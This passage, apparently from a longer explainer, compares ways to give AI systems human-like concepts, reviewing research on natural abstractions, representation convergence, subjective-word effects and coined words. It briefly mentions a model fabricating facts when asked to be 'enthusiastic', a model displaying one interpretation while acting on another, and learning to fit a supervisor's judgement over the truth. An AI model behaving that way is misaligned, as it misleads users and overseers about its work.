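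Male and female blue tits look almost identical to people. In the 1990s biologists found that the males' crowns reflect more ultraviolet light, which the birds can see and we can't. No combination of ordinary colour words separates the two, because their crowns look the same blue to us. To describe the difference, the biologists needed an instrument that measured ultraviolet light and a new basic term. A robot with only human colour concepts would need both before it could follow an instruction to sort the birds by crown colour as the birds see it.

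## Ways to lower the costs, and what each gives up

A robot could not use a list of human colour words to sort blue tits as the birds see one another, however carefully designers wrote the list. Designers can instead let the system learn its concepts from data. They can also keep a human vocabulary but revise it, confine it to the part of the system that works out what people want, check its meanings with the user, or add new words to it.

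### Leaving concepts to be learned

Most language models already work without an explicit list of concepts. They learn to predict text that people wrote, and in doing so pick up concepts that nobody had to state. This avoids nearly all the labour that went into Cyc, and the resulting prior is soft, meaning that evidence can override it.

The designers then have to hope that the learned concepts match people's. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a reason to expect that they will. AISafety.info gives the example of a wheel. A full description of a wheel's atoms would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a few numbers for its shape and rotation are enough to predict how it affects things at a distance. Any mind that deals with wheels would save effort by learning those few numbers. According to the hypothesis, short summaries like this exist for most of the world, very different minds converge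 on them, and people's ordinary concepts are roughly these summaries. A concept would then be natural because it helps with prediction, even if its definition in fundamental physics is long.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, an explicit prior does little harm, because human concepts are close to the ones a system would need anyway. It is also largely unnecessary, because training would produce those concepts, and a few examples would show which of them a word stands for. But even then, some instructions would use concepts that aren't needed for good prediction, such as impetus, or the tariff category that made tomatoes vegetables. According to AISafety.info, it is also unlikely that any specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is a natural abstraction, and the hypothesis itself is unsettled and still lacks a good technical definition.

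Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do most of the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share a conceptual prior, but it does not show that a machine would share it, because babies have similar brains and senses as well as a common world.

### How closely learned concepts match people's

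Studies of everyday objects give the most encouraging results. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgements from models that compared 1,854 objects three at a time. They found that 66 dimensions could account for the judgements, and that people could interpret those dimensions. The models grouped objects much as people do, and their dimensions matched patterns of activity in several regions of the human brain. Du and colleagues describe the models' concepts as fundamentally similar to people's but not identical.

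A model that closely matched human concepts would also learn people's faults. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind people's similarity judgements. Most are harmless, such as "food-related" or "metallic or artificial", but one is "feminine (stereotypical)", and a model that matched human concepts perfectly would learn it too.

Language models match people less closely on concepts that depend on the body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,400 words and found that the models captured the parts of a concept that don't involve sensing or moving much better than the parts that do. An earlier paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5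 and linked the improvement to GPT-4's training on images. A robot that learned "rough" and "gently" only from text may therefore need other training before it can follow instructions that use them.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models match people both in how they group items and in how typical each item is of its category. It compared the internal representations of more than 40 models with people's typicality ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from classic psychology experiments. When an algorithm sorted the models' representations into groups, the groups matched the human categories at about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But typicality in the models' representations, such as how typical a robin is of birds, mostly correlated with people's ratings at below 0.2. BERT, a small older model, matched the human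 categories as well as models a hundred times its size. If capable systems converged on human concepts, we would expect the larger models to do better.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress their concepts too much and lose meaning that people keep. They scored each way of grouping the items by a formula in which lower is better:

score = information in the grouping + β × average squared distance from the group's centre

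The models' groups scored better than the human categories, which the researchers take as a sign that people give up efficiency for richer meaning. This is weak evidence, because the algorithm that formed the models' groups minimizes the distances the score depends on. The typicality result is more convincing, but it relies on measuring closeness between representations, and a model might give sensible answers about typical birds without storing typicality that way. The study also excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because it needed access to internal representations.

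### Whether models converge on one another

Many researchers have compared models with each other instead of with people. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, even when one learned from text and another from images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this convergence overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

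Part of that evidence comes from the way researchers measured similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two problems. First, the usual scores compare how two models arrange the same n items. If each item's representation has d dimensions, even two unrelated models will get a positive score, which grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wider models look more alike. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

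Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the items in one model, so that any remaining similarity had to be an accident. They repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers, on many shuffles and counted only similarity above what the shuffles produced. Most of the convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. The models still matched on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Chance explains little of this match, because with 10 neighbours per item and 1,001 items, unrelated models would share only 1 per cent of neighbours.

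This kind of convergence is more modest, but useful. Agreement on neighbours helps a system extend a word to similar cases, although it may not help the system determine where the word stops applying. The machines also learned from text and photographs made by people, so their agreement can't show that the world alone would have led them to the same concepts.

### Words with unexpected side effects

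An interpreter can have roughly the right concept of a bird and still misunderstand "witty". Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, looked for such misunderstandings by comparing two thesauruses. The first recorded which words had similar effects on a model. For each word, such as "enthusiastic", they asked the model to write that way, then calculated how its internal representation of a neutral request would have to change to produce the same text. They averaged this change over 100 requests and treated two words as similar if their changes pointed in nearly the same direction. The second thesaurus recorded which effects people expected, using only judgements on which three annotators agreed.

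Where the thesauruses conflicted, the researchers tested the models on actual requests. When Mistral 7B edited its answers to be "witty", they became more "harassing" 78 per cent of the time. When asked for "enthusiastic" pieces, Llama 3 8B wrote more "dishonest" ones 97 per cent of the time. One enthusiastic article announced that the James Webb Space Telescope had detected water vapour in the Martian atmosphere and that this could be a sign of life.

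The percentages come from GPT-4 judging which of two texts was more harassing or dishonest, so a word with no effect would score around 50 per cent, or less if GPT-4 declared ties. One mild joke could be enough for a text to count as more harassing. The researchers picked the word pairs most likely to fail, and both models are small and several generations old. Even so, 97 per cent is far above chance, and users who ask for enthusiasm would not expect invented facts.

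Jones and colleagues suggest either replacing a troublesome word, for example by asking for "energetic" rather than "enthusiastic" writing, or training the model on texts that are both enthusiastic and honest. The second remedy is a small explicit prior, aimed at one word the model has learned badly. Relying on learned concepts and repairing particular failures seems a better use of effort than writing out a whole vocabulary, since models already handle most ordinary nouns well. This approach gives up the readable list that lets an engineer see in advance which concepts a system has. It also leaves whoever wrote the training data to choose whose concepts the system uses.

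### Refining the vocabulary

Designers who do want a list can start with ordinary language and improve it. Williams proposes three changes to English as a base vocabulary:

- take out words about meaning and thought, such as "refers";
- where a word draws an arbitrary boundary, add words for all the similar properties;
- take out words that involve confusions, false assumptions or mistaken ideas about what explains what.

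Engineers have no reason to make the first change. Its purpose is to keep a theory of reference from being circular, and people need words like "meant" to give instructions such as "open the file I meant".

The second change would help French speakers. If the base vocabulary has a word for each range of hue next to green, "vert" no longer needs a long definition, and the prior odds of 55 to 1 against the correct meaning become even. The robot would otherwise need about 600 tiles to reach even odds. Adding many neighbouring ranges does little harm. With 20 of them, each range starts with a probability of only about 5 per cent, but nearly every tile is sorted the same way under all of them, so the robot will usually choose the right bin whichever range it picks.

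Deciding which properties are similar enough to add is harder. Grue agrees with green on every tile seen so far. If "similar" meant "applies to the same past cases", designers would have to add grue as a basic term, and the preference for green would disappear. Colours can be compared by hue, which keeps grue out. Nobody has an equivalent measure for "abusive" or "urgent", so designers would have to rely on people's judgements of similarity, which bring back some of the differences between groups that the extra words were supposed to remove.

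Removing confused words could reduce inherited mistakes. Designers would drop "impetus" and replace Newton's "mass" with separate terms for rest mass and relativistic mass. But someone has to decide which words are confused, and even experts can get this wrong. Experts wrote the 2009 kidney formula that adjusted results by race, and a task force did not recommend a replacement until 2021. If kidney specialists had refined a medical vocabulary in 2009, they might well have kept race as a category. Designers can guard against such mistakes by checking each term against what happens to patients, recording why they kept it, and letting the people it describes challenge it, but this takes continuing work.

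Williams accepts that the choice of privileged terms is partly conventional. Whether "spork" is among them depends on whether we start with the English of 1900 or of 2000, and no deep fact settles which is right. Williams would be content with several slightly different relations of reference. In a factory, this could be a problem, because two robots with different vocabularies could put the same tile in different bins.

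Deleting a word also has a drawback, because people keep using it. An interpreter with a soft prior can rebuild the missing concept from a longer definition, but a concept bottleneck can't. A system that talks with people who believe in impetus therefore needs the concept of impetus somewhere in it, even if it never uses that concept to predict where a ball will land.

### Two vocabularies and the translation between them

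A system can keep a mistaken human concept without relying on it to predict or plan if it has two sets of concepts. It uses human concepts to work out what someone asked for, and the best concepts available to predict the world and plan. AlphaZero did a simple version of this, using its own concepts to reach a goal set by humans. In most other tasks, the system also has to translate the goal from the first set of concepts into the second.

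Wentworth and Lorell prove when such a translation must exist. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is A and Bob's is B. The theorem needs two conditions:

1. **Redundancy.** Anyone could work out A from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.
2. **Mediation.** Once we know B, the first observation tells us nothing more about the second: P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) × P(X₂ | B).

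B must contain whatever the two observations have in common, and A is something they have in common, so B determines A. If A satisfies both conditions itself, Wentworth and Lorell call it a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. We can find the temperature from any large enough part of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one part don't help us predict the details of a distant part. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that within their setup only natural latents have this guarantee. Small departures from the conditions cause only small errors in the translation.

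Suppose the two observations are photographs of the same tile, and a crack would show in both. Then "cracked" satisfies redundancy, and any system whose variables capture everything the photographs share must contain information about cracks. If the observations are instead the left and right halves of the tile, a crack in one corner doesn't show in the other half, so redundancy fails and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system contains this information.

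The theorem leaves designers with several difficulties. It assumes that Alice and Bob predict the same observations, so it doesn't apply to someone who expects a dropped ball to fall straight down. It also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. If Bob's variables are grue, bleen and the date, they determine which tiles are green, but only through a definition with four connectives.

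Someone must also find the translation, usually from examples that people have labelled. Suppose a supervisor glances at a thousand tiles and marks the ones that look cracked. A translation that means "cracked" will disagree with a few of the labels, because some scratches look like cracks. A translation that means "looks cracked to the supervisor" may fit every label, so training that rewards fit will favor it, even though the factory needs to find tiles that are actually cracked. The system needs a prior to choose well, so part of the original problem of interpretation remains in translating between the two vocabularies.

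Some human concepts have no counterpart in the system's own vocabulary. A user who says "pick up the ball when its impetus has run out" has in mind a kind of force that doesn't exist. The robot can still act sensibly by inferring what the user would see at that moment, which is a ball that has stopped rolling. Other concepts have more than one counterpart. Newton's "mass" corresponds to two modern quantities, and the choice between them makes no practical difference for a cart but a large one in a particle accelerator. A good translator would detect when the counterparts start to lead to different results and treat the instruction as ambiguous from then on.

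Using two vocabularies can help a system understand users while still being right about the world. But developers must maintain both, and translating between them can introduce errors that examining either one alone won't reveal. The evidence is still limited. In the maze experiments by Rane and colleagues, modelling people's mistaken picture of the maze improved inferences about their goals, but the researchers had supplied that picture by hand. A system with the right concept may also fail to mention it, as happened with the models that had the correct fact but didn't correct the user.

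### Asking the user

When a translation or a meaning is uncertain, the system can ask the user. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". A designer might add bright colours and cartoons when the person wanted bold shapes and less text, and either is a reasonable reading of the request.

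With most systems, the user can respond only by correcting the result. If the user asks for a poster to be "less childish", the system might change the colours when the problem was the cartoons, or spoil something that was already right. Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system show how it has interpreted the request, including which features it treats as important, what each should be like, how they constrain one another and which have priority. The user can then add "amount of text" to the list, put readability above novelty, or say that the poster should resemble a museum display and not a birthday invitation.

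The researchers based this framework on earlier work in psychology and design and more than 200 hours of discussion among themselves, and they support it with worked examples. It is a plausible account of how misunderstandings get repaired, but it includes no measurements of how much time repairs save or how many questions people will tolerate.

A simple calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Let e₀ be the chance of misunderstanding without the question, e₁ the chance with it, L the cost of a misunderstanding and c the cost of answering. The system should ask if:

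(e₀ − e₁) × L > c

The survey by Marti and colleagues suggests, as a rough estimate, that a system would be wrong about half the time if it relied on someone else's answer and about 12 per cent of the time if it asked the user. If a misunderstanding wastes 20 minutes of work, asking saves 7.6 minutes on average. For a clear instruction, a question might reduce the chance of error only from 2 to 1 per cent, which saves an average of 12 seconds, less time than most people would need to read the question and reply. Someone who gives 100 instructions a day and spends 30 seconds answering a question after each would spend 50 minutes a day answering questions.

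The system can reduce this burden by choosing its questions well. The French speaker's robot needed about 600 tiles only because so few of them were borderline. If it picks out the borderline tiles and asks whether each is "vert", it needs only about 12 answers. Examples also work better than definitions, because a question in words, such as "do you mean green in the strict sense?", can itself be misunderstood, while two drafts of a poster show the difference directly. The system has to ask first, because people usually expect others to share their concepts and so don't think to explain them.

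Asking the user has limits that better questions won't remove. The user may be absent, or may share a mistaken category with everyone else. One supervisor's answer can't settle a rule that applies to a whole factory. The interpretation a system displays may also differ from the one that controls its behavior, and Subramonyam and colleagues are careful not to assume that the two match. For example, a model could display "energetic" as its interpretation of "enthusiastic", get the user's approval, and then write an article full of invented discoveries.

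### Coining words for machine concepts

Sometimes neither the user nor the designers have a word for the concept that matters. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should then invent one. A new word could stand for a human concept that a model lacks, or for a concept that a model has and people don't.

Hewitt and colleagues answer several objections. One is that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests. They reply that the gap between the models' concepts and ours is likely to widen once machines surpass people, because by definition we don't yet know how to do what such machines can do. Another objection is that existing words are enough, since we can always describe a concept at length. They accept this, but compare it to describing a house every time we want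 to mention one. A short word is also easy to combine with others, as in "houseboat", and it avoids the scoring rule's penalty for a long definition.

This is easy to try with language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word, put it into ordinary requests, and train only its embedding on pairs of better and worse answers. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before for anyone who doesn't use the word.

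The paper reports three demonstrations with Gemma, a fairly small model from Google:

- **Length.** When asked for answers of a stated length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, the ordinary model never complied. When a new word replaced "ensure" in the request, it complied much more often.
- **Diversity.** The model had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing succeeds within n tries with probability 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is 69 per cent for 10 tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20 per cent chance. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses far more varied.
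- **The model's own idea of "good".** The researchers trained a word on answers that Gemma had itself rated highly. Requests for "extremely good" answers in this sense produced effusive ones, which Gemma rated at 3.8 out of 5 on average. "Extremely not good" often produced refusals, and the average rating was 3.2.

The first two demonstrations taught the model familiar human concepts. Only the third named a machine's concept, and it is the weakest because the difference of 0.6 points is small and people could have described a taste for effusive answers in English.

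*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on seven concepts, such as short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers. The new word for each concept needed 2,100 training examples. On average, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the examples, but the word for long answers closed only 36 per cent.

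The researchers also asked the model what the new words meant. Replacing the words in requests with the model's longer explanations closed 83 per cent of the gap, so the explanations often captured in English what the model had learned. For a word that meant single-sentence answers, the model gave "lack" as a synonym. No English speaker would understand a request for "a lack answer", but it cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Familiar words can therefore have meanings that models share and people don't, much as "enthusiastic" did for Llama 3.

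The main drawback of a coined word is that people have to learn it. An embedding is only numbers to a human reader, and an explanation in English helps only if it is accurate. The new word also works in only one model, so designers would have to train it again for the next. In these experiments, the models could read the new words but not write them. Some of this may become easier if better models can pick up a new word from a few examples, as people do. When the researchers put ten examples in the request instead of training an embedding, Gemma did poorly, but the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well.

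### The designs compared

The table compares the five designs on the four costs of built-in human concepts. "Experiment" means at least one test supports the entry, sometimes only on small models or in games. "Argument" means the entry rests on reasoning.

| Design | Inherited errors | Whose concepts | Correcting users | Lost capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn concepts from human data | Remain (experiment) | Those of whoever wrote the data (experiment) | Models often know the fact but don't say it (experiment) | Lower than with a fixed list (experiment) |
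| Refine the vocabulary | Lower, once someone recognises the error (argument) | Less bias against neighbouring categories (argument) | Easier, if the system still understands the old terms (argument) | Slightly lower (argument) |
| Use two vocabularies | Lower in planning (argument) | Unchanged (argument) | Possible, if the translation is right (argument) | Lower (experiment, in games) |
| Ask the user | Remain if the user shares them (argument) | Fits one user, but can't settle shared rules (argument) | Can tell a mistake from a different meaning (argument) | Little change (argument) |
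| Coin new words | Less risk of mistaking a machine's concept for a human one (argument) | Those of whoever picks the examples (argument) | Easier, once users learn the word (argument) | Lower (experiment, on small models) |
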